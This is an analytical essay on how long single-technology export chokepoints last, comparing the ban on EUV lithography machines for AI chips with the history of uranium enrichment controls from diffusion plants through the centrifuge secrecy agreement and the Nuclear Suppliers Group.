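# The durability of lithography chokepoints for AI chips, judged against controls on uranium enrichment

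## What a single-technology chokepoint is and how to measure whether it lasts

Makers of the most advanced AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest commercial method of printing circuit patterns on silicon. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells EUV machines. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to China, and export controls have kept them out since. The ban is an example of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling the chips it depends on and the machines that make them. It works through a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that so few suppliers can perform that denying access to it blocks the later steps.

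A ban on a single technology is vulnerable because manufacturers can make most products in more than one way. A government that denies a rival one production route gives it a strong reason to try the others. Since 1945, governments have tried to limit who can enrich uranium, a step toward both reactor fuel and nuclear weapons, and in that time engineers have brought one enrichment method after another into use. The record of uranium enrichment controls covers eight decades, compared with seven years for controls on EUV lithography. Comparing them requires some knowledge of both technologies and a measure of how long a control lasted that applies equally to enrichment plants and chip factories.

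### Why governments reach for chips

Developers of AI systems need data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave an early full statement of the case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They base it on four properties. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that can draw dozens of megawatts. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one person's calculation cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and check their rated speed. Finally, its supply chain is very concentrated.

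Data and algorithms do much worse on these tests. A published method is only text, so anyone who has downloaded it can share it for free. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

A ban on one machine depends mostly on supply being concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a single company, Taiwan's TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on ASML for its EUV machines. That has changed little. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, still calls the supply chain "extremely concentrated", with a small number of factories making virtually all high-end AI chips and a handful of suppliers behind the EUV machines and the high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips that AI processors need to run at full speed). American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, using Stanford University's 2026 AI Index,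 reports that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provide 96 percent of global AI computing capacity.

Control over the supply chain can lose value even if the chain stays this concentrated, because better algorithms reach the same result with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 after five years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that any single point of control will be circumvented, citing algorithmic adaptation, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. Given unlimited time, that is hard to dispute, but without an estimate of when it will happen, it doesn't much help a government decide whether a ban is worthwhile. Sastry and colleagues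 had already suggested that controls on compute may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. On that view, a control that fails after fifteen years may still have been a good one.

### Lithography, nodes and yield

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the lithography machine as a projector. For each layer, the machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and optics shrink the image before it reaches the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again.

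How fine a pattern it can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k is a factor that depends on the printing process. To print finer features, a toolmaker can shorten the wavelength or improve the optics. The previous generation of machines, immersion DUV, focuses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) through a layer of water. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, and without it the aperture could not exceed 1. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives about 143 for immersion DUV and 41 for EUV, so the shorter wavelength more than makes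 up for the lower aperture. In practice, the finest features are 38 nm for immersion DUV, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*, and 13 nm for the standard EUV machine, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

EUV light has such a short wavelength that most materials, including lenses, absorb it, so the machine steers it with mirrors inside a vacuum chamber. The machine makes the light by vaporising droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. ASML spent more than €6 billion and 17 years developing the technology.

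Even the most advanced factories use EUV only for the most intricate layers of a chip and print the rest on DUV machines. A chipmaker cut off from EUV can therefore still print most of the layers. For the intricate ones, it can use multipatterning, which builds one fine pattern from several coarser printing steps.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing with a node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number used to give the size of a real feature. Since roughly the 22 or 28 nm generation it has matched nothing measurable on the chip, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out. This is why a machine that resolves 13 nm can make chips of the 5 nm node. Intel's "10 nm" chips are also about as dense as the "7 nm" chips of TSMC and Samsung. A rule against equipment for "7 nm chips" therefore has no fixed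 physical meaning until a regulator defines it.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large chips. At a yield of 80 percent it makes 48,000 working chips a month. At 20 percent it makes 12,000, at nearly the same cost. Low yield is usually the problem for a chipmaker that uses an awkward production method. It can show a working chip early and still lose money on every wafer for years.

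### Enrichment and its four routes

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, a slightly lighter form. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with somewhat more of it than natural uranium contains, and a uranium weapon needs far more. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to use very small physical differences to separate them, which makes enrichment slow and expensive.

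In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton ranks enrichment and reprocessing as the two most sensitive nuclear technologies. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which gives a state a second way to get weapon material. Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a state that starts with information taken from others. Knowledge of weapon design is as easy to copy as any other knowledge, but Sastry and colleagues note that in recent cases it has often not been enough to produce a weapon. The obstacle is getting the material. Governments cannot simply outlaw enrichment, because the nuclear power industry relies on it and the same kind of plant can make either reactor fuel or weapon material.

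Four enrichment methods matter for the history. Gaseous diffusion passes uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. The gas centrifuge, which now dominates the world market, spins the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Laser enrichment uses light tuned to affect only one uranium isotope.

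### Two ways to write a control

A route-specific control restricts the equipment used in one named production route. The 2019 ban is an example, since it covers EUV machines but not other printing equipment. A capability-based control restricts any tool that reaches a stated performance, whatever its method. The American rules of 2022 and 2023 on finished AI chips come close to this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes them as defining restricted chips by performance thresholds, so they cover a new company's new design if it is fast enough.

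When somebody finds another route, a well-drawn capability rule already covers it, but a route-specific list doesn't until officials notice the route, agree that it matters and write a new entry. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute policy paper that argues for tighter controls, recommends moving lithography rules toward capability. It argues that present rules depend on the node or on the buyer's declared use, so a machine sold for older chips can end up printing advanced ones. It proposes thresholds based on aperture, wavelength, immersion and overlay accuracy, which is how precisely successive layers line up.

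Three of those four describe an optical projector. Nanoimprint, which prints a pattern by pressing a mould into a soft layer on the wafer, needs no projection lens and no water, so a threshold on aperture or wavelength would not cover it. A rule can appear to limit capability even though its units of measurement apply to only one technology. A limit on the finest feature a tool can print would apply to more technologies, but regulators would have to test what each machine can do instead of reading its specifications.

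Capability rules also cost more in lost trade because they cover older machines used in ordinary industry. The American Enterprise Institute expects them to cause friction with the Netherlands because Chinese buyers accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024.

Governments combine these types with restrictions on who the buyer is and how the buyer intends to use the product. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists all of these as parts of current American policy, along with a rule that extends American licensing to foreign machines made with American technology.

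### Three measures of durability

One can measure how long a control lasts by counting the years from its start to first output, when an alternative route first yields a working product, and to volume output, when that route yields enough to matter strategically. A separate measure, the list lag, is the time from when a route is known to be in use or feasible to when it is added to export control lists. It shows how quickly regulators respond, and it can be zero if they list a route as soon as it looks workable.

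An invented case shows how far apart these can be. Suppose only one firm makes a furnace that can cast a certain turbine blade, and in year 0 its government bans sales of the furnace to a rival state. In year 3 the rival's engineers cut a working blade from solid metal, but this takes them a week, and most of their blades crack in testing. They make 40 that year, when their air force needs 10,000. In year 9 the exporting government adds the cutting machines to its control list. In year 14 the rival's output passes 10,000.

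The ban held for three years measured by first output and fourteen measured by volume output. Newspapers in year 3 would have reported that it had failed, but fourteen years could easily be longer than the engine stayed in service. The list lag, from the first blade to the new entry, was six years, and the rival could buy cutting machines freely throughout. An earlier listing might have delayed volume output further.

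A gap of this size is realistic. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV tools from 2006, and commercial chip production with EUV began in 2019, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. They therefore forecast the date of large-scale commercial manufacture and give little weight to a few working chips made under controlled conditions. They study a rival that copies the denied machine, so the method stays the same and only the supplier changes. The same counts apply, because a copied machine ends the chokepoint just as another method would.

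Volume output has to be defined by a threshold. For uranium, the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a benchmark, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive. That amount is measured in kilograms and does not change from year to year, so a small plant can reach it. No agency has set a benchmark for chips, and the choice depends on the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to prevent one dangerous AI model, the threshold is the number of chips needed for a single training run, which Barnett puts at 10,000 to 100,000. If it is to stay ahead of a rival's industry, the threshold is a share of output. IAPS expects China to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do, which is far from volume output when measured by share. China may well have passed the training-run threshold, however, since Huawei's target for 2026 was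 1.6 million processor chips, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Algorithmic progress lowers that threshold every year for a model of fixed ability, while the leading developers keep using more compute.

The counts do not measure how much of the delay a control caused. Some analysts cited by Sastry and colleagues worry that the American rules of October 2022 sped up China's drive for its own chip industry, while others reply that the drive began long before. Where a rival has yet to reach volume output, the count is only a minimum. Judged by share of output, the EUV ban has lasted at least seven years.

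## From diffusion plants to the centrifuge secrecy agreement, 1942 to 1974

Uranium enrichment, like advanced chipmaking, seemed at first to have only one practical route. Through the 1940s and most of the 1950s, Western officials equated enrichment with gaseous diffusion, and a diffusion plant was so large and expensive that few governments could consider building one. The American government also kept the technology secret, but a country that learned it would still have had to pay for a plant.

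### The diffusion plant as a barrier

The usual picture of a diffusion plant came from K-25, which the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. President Roosevelt had approved it on an estimate of $100 million, according to a Department of Energy history, but the department's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* gives its cost as $500 million. The building stood on 44 acres, and the National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* calls it the largest in the world at the time. *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* gives the workforce as 12,000, while the K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* puts peak employment at just over 25,000 in May 1945, possibly because it counts construction crews.

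Some published claims about wartime electricity use at Oak Ridge appear too high. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, writes that by 1945 the K-25 plant used nearly three times as much power as Detroit, in a passage that *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reprints. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project's construction district, claimed that Oak Ridge as a whole took one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked Nichols's claim against wartime records and found that the whole site used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in its peak month, August 1945, or 0.9 percent of national generation. Most of that power went to the electromagnetic plant next door to K-25. The Detroit comparison is hard to reconcile with these figures. If K-25 used less than 0.9 percent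 of the country's electricity and that was three times Detroit's share, then an industrial city with more than 1 percent of the population used less than 0.3 percent of the power.

Diffusion came to use an enormous amount of electricity in the 1950s, when the United States added more plants. By 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the American nuclear programme after the war, used 6.7 percent of the country's electricity. The figure comes from Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*, quoted in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. By 1955 the AEC's capital investment had reached almost $9 billion, more than that of General Motors, DuPont, Goodyear, Alcoa and the two largest steelmakers combined.

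Costs on this scale kept out most countries, but not all. Britain built diffusion plants and was making highly enriched uranium by 1954. China had already begun building a diffusion plant at Lanzhou with Soviet technology by December 1959, when the AEC's director of classification, Charles Marshall, expected it to go without diffusion technology for many years. China finished the plant in 1963.

### The route the Manhattan Project dropped

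American scientists at first put more hope in the centrifuge than in diffusion, which the British preferred. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee judged the centrifuge further advanced. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, the outlook had turned grim a year later because test machines separated much less uranium than theory predicted, shook badly at certain speeds, and had repeated motor and bearing failures. On 12 November 1942 the committee overseeing the project approved full-scale diffusion and electromagnetic plants and left the centrifuge with a small research budget. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, declined to extend the centrifuge work.

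The centrifuge was closer to working by then than this account suggests. Using Army documents, Reed found in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed and that pilot units had come near the enrichment predicted by theory. Groves wanted the method most likely to produce a bomb during the war, and his choice was reasonable, but it was little evidence of what a small team could do with the centrifuge given ten more years.

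Because the United States had already paid for diffusion plants, it had little need for a substitute, and in 1951 the AEC ended the centrifuge research that Jesse Beams had continued at the University of Virginia. Kleemans (2023) points out in *Dreams of Declassification* that countries without diffusion plants, such as West Germany and the Netherlands, had good reason to return to the centrifuge.

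### Develop and deny, 1946 to 1954

Acton calls American policy in these years "develop and deny", meaning that the United States built nuclear technology and refused to transfer any of it. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, shut out even wartime allies, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *USAEC, David Lilienthal and Oak Ridge*. Opponents of nuclear exports stopped a shipment of a harmless iron isotope to Norway.

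American, British and Canadian declassification officials concluded in September 1948 that "even perfect secrecy does not preserve a scientific fact for an indefinite time." They reasoned that a competent rival would make the discovery for itself, and that after that secrecy would mainly slow down those who practised it.

In 1946, while working in Copenhagen, the Dutch physicist Jaap Kistemaker and a colleague asked the American physicist Ernest Lawrence for information about the electromagnetic separator, and Lawrence refused. Kistemaker returned to the Netherlands and built one, which produced its first enriched uranium, a few milligrams, in the summer of 1953. John Cockcroft, who directed the British research centre at Harwell, said a yield of that order was "of no interest to us". Judged by first output, American secrecy about this method held for seven years against a small country,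 but the Dutch never used the method to enrich uranium in volume.

Kistemaker believed his machine had forced Washington to publish its own data on the method. Kleemans doubts it, because American officials had stopped treating milligram quantities as sensitive by February 1950, after the first Soviet bomb test. They were trying to protect their lead over the Soviet Union, which a Dutch laboratory did not affect. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in December 1953, and a revised Atomic Energy Act in 1954 ended the policy of withholding all nuclear technology, but Washington continued to withhold enrichment technology.

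### Three centrifuges for Brazil

The first test of that narrower denial came the same year. Burr (2015), an analyst at the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, reconstructed it from State Department files. Brazil wanted its own nuclear industry. In June 1954 an American diplomat in Rio de Janeiro reported that the Brazilians had secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges from Wilhelm Groth, a physical chemist at the University of Bonn who had worked on them during the war. Brazil also openly ordered three low-capacity centrifuges from a German firm, Sartorius-Werke, and asked the Allied authorities then occupying West Germany to approve the sale.

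Occupation law tightly limited uranium enrichment, and the State Department called the sale "contrary to U.S. interests". On 9 November 1954 the occupation's Military Security Board rejected it. Washington asked that the Brazilians not be told of its part in the decision. Burr has found no record of exactly why the Department objected. The three machines would have taken many years to make enough material for a single weapon, so he thinks the Department probably opposed letting almost any country have even basic enrichment equipment before there were international rules.

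The refusal was short-lived because it rested on occupation powers that were about to end, and American officials knew that West Germany would then decide for itself. A few years later the Germans delivered the centrifuges to Brazil. In 1960 a State Department official described them to Congress as "slightly obsolete" and of no particular concern. Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil could simply copy the machines, and Marshall replied that it could not, because they were hard to make and the Brazilians lacked the knowledge. The same reasoning supported the later policy of controlling know-how, since a country could own a centrifuge without being able to reproduce it.

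### What the centrifuge could do by 1960

Much of the centrifuge know-how came from the Soviet Union. After the war, Soviet authorities put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on enrichment by the Black Sea. One of them, an Austrian named Gernot Zippe, helped to solve reliability problems that the Manhattan Project had failed to solve. Zippe returned home in 1956. The next spring he went to a symposium in Amsterdam, although Kistemaker, its organiser, had turned down his application. There he learned that he was well ahead of everyone in the West. After a two-hour private talk with him, Kistemaker's group changed its centrifuge design within days. Zippe also briefed American officials in 1957 and then repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia on an unclassified contract.

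This led the AEC to ask its contractor Union Carbide how quickly other countries might use centrifuges to make a bomb. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) published the resulting study, dated 26 February 1960. The study sorted countries into three classes by industrial and educational development, and estimated how long each would take to start producing highly enriched uranium in a small, secret plant. The estimates were revised in 1964, after an American team of no more than 15 people built a working cascade (a set of linked centrifuges) within 15 months.

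| Class of country | Examples in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without American knowledge | 1964 estimate, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y, intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Z, non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help from a class X country | not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

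The comparison with diffusion worried officials as much as the dates did. A small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, against hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant, and would fit in a modest building. A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, concluded in 1961 that inspectors would have a "very poor" chance of finding a centrifuge plant that its builders meant to hide. The size of diffusion plants had limited their spread by making them expensive and conspicuous, and the centrifuge removed both obstacles.

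The 1960 figures were guesses about a technology that barely existed, made without evidence that anyone had yet run even two centrifuges linked together. Practical experience seems to have made Union Carbide's analysts more cautious, since the 1964 estimates of the time a country would need working alone are longer. Comparing the two columns for 1964 also gives an official estimate of how long withholding American knowledge would delay a country, about three years for an industrial country and about two for an intermediate one.

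### The secrecy agreement of 1960 and 1961

By the spring of 1960 Kistemaker had cabled Groth in triumph that the Dutch were separating uranium. The West German programme was the most extensive in the world, as far as the AEC knew, and both countries worked in the open because they wanted cheap reactor fuel. The AEC could classify American research, but that would achieve little if the Germans kept publishing theirs. It considered declassifying its own results in exchange for access to the European work. Secretary of State Christian Herter and the AEC's chairman, John McCone, chose instead to ask the allies to keep their work secret.

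American and West German officials saw the difficulties. Arthur Hartman, in the State Department's European bureau, warned in March 1960 that secret nuclear research in Germany would look like weapons research. He added that German companies might suspect Washington of guarding its monopoly on reactor fuel and tell both governments "to go to hell". Hartman preferred an internationally controlled plant, or development under Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Farley (1960), writing for the State Department in *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Program*, discussed the risk that information inside Euratom might reach the French, whom Washington did not trust with it. Karl Carstens of the German Foreign Ministry feared a legal challenge to secrecy, since West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons to join the Western European Union, a defence pact.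 He suggested asking scientists to police themselves.

British experts raised what was probably the most serious objection. They thought enough had already been published for a country to build inefficient centrifuges and still make weapon material with them. The American team conceded that this was possible but relayed what Kistemaker had told it in The Hague a few days earlier, that the Germans had published a lot of their research but not the practical know-how, and that this might be the "key". The American position came to depend on that distinction. Charles Sullivan of the State Department told Congress that the aim was to classify "any further developments", and he did not claim that published information could be recalled.

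McCone defended the plan but acknowledged its limits. He told Herter that secrecy and export controls could work only "for a while", and that the longer-term answer might be to flood the market with American reactor fuel so cheap that nobody else would enter. Low prices would have deterred companies more than governments that wanted a bomb. In August 1960 he told the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that an advanced country like Switzerland could develop centrifuges if it chose, and that getting the secret under control might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

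An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July and found the Germans more willing to accept secrecy than it had expected. Their main condition was that Britain and the Netherlands do the same. German law barred Bonn from classifying research that was unclassified in either country, so one refusal could have undone the arrangement. Britain already kept its centrifuge work secret. In the last months of 1960, Dutch and German delegations agreed to base their own rules on the American classification guide, according to *Jaap Kistemaker en uraniumverrijking in Nederland 1945-1962* (Streefland, 2017). All Dutch and German centrifuge work became secret on 10 March 1961.

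The negotiations partly undermined the secrecy they were meant to secure. In August 1960 the trade publication *Nucleonics Week* printed an accurate account of the confidential talks in Bonn, which infuriated the Germans. On 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories describing the centrifuge as a cheaper way to make an atomic bomb. Two days later the German Foreign Ministry confirmed the new secrecy and attributed it to American suggestions. Burr notes that the coverage made the technology's potential better known around the world. It also revealed that four governments thought the centrifuge dangerous.

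The agreement remained unwritten. The AEC's next chairman, Glenn Seaborg, reported in 1965 that the Germans strongly opposed American proposals to formalise it, probably to keep their freedom of action. Groth had conceded in 1960 that secrecy might have a "marginal utility". In 1998 Kistemaker called the whole thing ridiculous, because such developments could not stay secret.

### Thirteen years by the three measures

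The diffusion chokepoint lasted about fifteen years in the West if measured by first output, from the completion of K-25 in 1945 to the Dutch separation of uranium by centrifuge in 1960. It ended sooner in the Soviet Union, where the centrifuge was already a success in the 1950s. Large-scale centrifuge output in the West took another decade or more. Kernenergie in Nederland records that construction began in the 1960s at Almelo, in the Netherlands, on a factory to make centrifuges for a pilot plant. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to enrich uranium jointly through a consortium called Urenco. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, says the treaty was also an attempt to curb the spread of the technology.

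How long the secrecy agreement held should be counted separately, because its members already had the centrifuge when they made it and wanted to keep it from everyone else. According to the National Security Archive, industrial centrifuge enrichment stayed within a handful of countries until the mid-1970s, when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took blueprints from the Dutch plant. Measured by volume output, the agreement had therefore held for at least thirteen years by 1974.

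It is less certain how much of that delay the secrecy caused. On Union Carbide's 1964 estimates, an industrial or intermediate country that started alone in 1961 could have had a small plant by about 1970. The estimates may have been too short, but it is at least as likely that few countries tried. Israel, which American officials named as a concern in 1960, had turned to plutonium, which centrifuge secrecy could not prevent, and in 1959 Norway agreed to supply heavy water for its reactor. An AEC task force concluded around January 1967 that the restrictions should stay, but conceded that a country might make "significant progress" from unclassified information. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that even Kemp, whose later survey of centrifuge programmes made him a leading critic of technology controls, holds that access to technology constrained countries until the 1970s and 1980s.

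The list lag depends on what counts as a listing. The four governments had centrifuge research under secrecy within four years of Zippe's first briefing in Washington and about a year after the Union Carbide study, which was quick given that several countries had to align their laws. But secrecy covers only information, and foreign buyers could also seek equipment. Germany required export licences for centrifuges and was reluctant to grant them outside NATO, but other suppliers had no common list of what to refuse. The nuclear exporters published their first shared list in 1974, fourteen years after Union Carbide had described the risk.

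## Control lists and the routes they missed, 1974 to 1994

The nuclear exporters' shared list of 1974 grew out of a clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Treaty members promised not to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make or process it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material came under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out. The treaty did not define the quoted phrase, so from 1971 fifteen supplier governments met informally in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a meaning.

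### One line for enrichment

The group responded with the trigger list, which the IAEA published in September 1974. The Zangger Committee (2026) explains in a paper for that year's NPT review conference that exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards. The list was meant to bring trade under inspection and banned nothing outright. A government could approve the sale of a listed item to a country outside the treaty if the buyer promised not to use the material for explosives, accepted IAEA safeguards on it, and passed the item on only under the same terms.

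The control list in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) had seven entries for reactors and their parts, several with numerical limits. It had only one for enrichment, which covered equipment "especially designed or prepared for the separation of isotopes of uranium". An annex meant to clarify the entries named two particular machines for reprocessing, but for enrichment it added only that the entry meant each major item of such equipment.

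The line named no production route, so it covered diffusion, centrifuges and methods nobody had yet tried, much as a capability-based control would. But whether it applied depended on the purpose for which the maker had designed the equipment, not on what the equipment could do. A company whose product had ordinary industrial customers could truthfully say that it had not designed the product for enrichment, and a licensing officer had no description of a centrifuge part to check an order against.

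### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, three months before governments sent the trigger list to the IAEA. India had relied on Canadian and American technology, including a Canadian reactor that came without safeguards. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff discussed the test on 31 July and had the idea of bringing the main suppliers together. They wanted a new forum because France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT. Charles Van Doren, an American official, thought the Zangger Committee was unacceptable to France because of its link to the treaty.

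The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Historians usually date the system of nuclear export controls from these meetings. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) used since-opened British files to argue that the group was unfinished when it stopped meeting in 1977, and that its members completed it only in the 1990s.

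Nuclear supplier governments agreed on most of the guidelines by November 1975, and fifteen had adopted them when the IAEA published the text in February 1978. They undertook to "exercise restraint" in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. A country that bought an enrichment plant had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 percent in it without the supplier's consent. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) names equipment for diffusion, the centrifuge, and two lesser enrichment methods, the jet nozzle and the vortex. It does not name electromagnetic or laser separation.

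One rule shows how closely the drafters tied controls to particular routes. If a country bought an enrichment plant, suppliers would presume for at least twenty years that any further plant it built "of the same type", meaning one that used the same or a similar physical process, used the transferred technology, and safeguards would have to apply to it. Under this rule, a country that bought a diffusion plant and later built a centrifuge plant on its own would not have to accept safeguards on the centrifuge plant.

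The members failed to agree on two larger matters. One was whether to require full-scope safeguards, which meant selling only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Without this condition, a country could admit inspectors to the plant it had bought and keep them out of one it had built. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted the condition. France refused because it regarded the NPT as discriminatory and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee in which Western allies could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc.

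The other was dual-use items, which have both ordinary industrial uses and sensitive ones. Officials at the time called them "grey areas". The group touched on them between 1975 and 1977 but, according to Stewart, never discussed them seriously. A British official described the dilemma in January 1979. If a government treated every dual-use export as sensitive, it would badly hurt its industry, and if it accepted every reasonable explanation from a buyer, some goods would go to weapons programmes.

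### Washington concentrates on plutonium

President Carter took office in January 1977 determined to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he saw reprocessing as the main danger. On 7 April he announced that the United States would give up commercial reprocessing at home and oppose it abroad. His administration's most urgent case was a French contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan.

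The emphasis on reprocessing helped end the NSG's meetings. Carter's officials put their effort into a new international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which they hoped would persuade other countries that reprocessing was unnecessary. Joseph Nye, who ran the policy, later told Stewart that the study sidelined the question of full-scope safeguards. France opposed further meetings, partly because developing countries already suspected the suppliers of ganging up on them. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to continue, but after a session on 20 and 21 September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

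American intelligence was also looking mainly at plutonium. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes a 1974 estimate that a country might secretly build centrifuges but was "highly unlikely" to do so without some sign reaching Washington. An update in December 1975 put Pakistan's earliest possible date for a bomb at 1978, assuming it would use plutonium. American analysts had already made this mistake with China, expecting its first test to use plutonium, but the weapon it tested in 1964 used enriched uranium. The Archive suggests that the tight secrecy around centrifuges may have made officials confident that the technology would not leak.

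By Stewart's account, A. Q. Khan passed Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974, returned home in 1975 to run the enrichment programme, and had working centrifuges by 1978. An American memorandum of March 1978, published by the National Security Archive, records an American official telling the British that his government had no information of any centrifuge work in Pakistan. The conference paper *Maintain Impediments* finds that the Carter administration learned of the programme in stages, and that French and British intelligence was crucial to this.

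Khan had been working on centrifuges for about two years when France began to withdraw from the reprocessing plant deal, so the dates do not support the idea that blocking the plant pushed Pakistan towards centrifuges. Pakistan was following both routes at once, and the pressure on France closed one of them. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan of its decision in March 1977, but the withdrawal seems to have taken longer. Diplomatic cables in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* show French officials in September 1978 insisting that the deal was dead while refusing to put this in writing.

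The campaign achieved its aim. Pakistan tried to finish the plant alone and made little progress for decades. But in April 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan because of the enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help and offered it $400 million, which its ruler, General Zia, dismissed as "peanuts".

### Britain and the inverters

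Britain got the first clue in 1976, when its officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that are common in industry and that centrifuge plants also need. The trigger list did not cover them. The British government controlled its own exports and asked other manufacturing countries to do the same. It did not seek an international list of dual-use items because there were no NSG meetings where it could raise the problem.

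The Department of Trade reluctantly agreed to control inverter exports. In October 1978 it still doubted that export controls could prevent proliferation in this case and worried about the effect on ordinary trade, but it saw no other practical way to block a pending sale. The government announced the control in November, two years after the first warning and too late to stop an earlier shipment. It then approached five countries that it believed made inverters and six more that might. It did not approach other countries that could have made them if they wished, including the Soviet Union, India and Brazil.

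According to Stewart, Britain approached governments one by one because officials feared that the Soviet Union, an NSG member, would exploit the matter politically, and because France preferred informal contacts.

The Wilson Center calls Britain's effort to control inverter exports "too little, too late". The control stopped some sales, but it covered only one item. In December 1978 the CIA warned that Pakistan might soon have the main components it still lacked, and Pakistani engineers later learned to make inverters themselves. By the time other governments had considered the control, Pakistan needed foreign suppliers less.

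The American effort was larger. Beginning in November 1978, the State Department sent about 300 formal protests and requests to other governments over three years. The first was mainly about the reprocessing plant and secondarily about inverters. The replies to it showed how much depended on having a common list. Swedish officials worried that it would be hard to control exports that were not on the NSG list. A West German diplomat said his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases of dual-use equipment there. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later claimed that tighter controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years. That figure is plausible and close to what Union Carbide's analysts had estimated in 1964 for industrial and intermediate countries, but the agency was judging a policy it had helped to run,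 and nobody could observe how fast Pakistan would have moved without them.

Their estimate of nine years for a non-industrial country with foreign advisers and imported equipment also held up fairly well. In January 1979 American intelligence expected Pakistan to test a uranium weapon, possibly by 1983 but more likely in 1984, nine years after Khan's return. Pakistan stole its foreign knowledge instead of getting it from advisers, but the timetable was similar.

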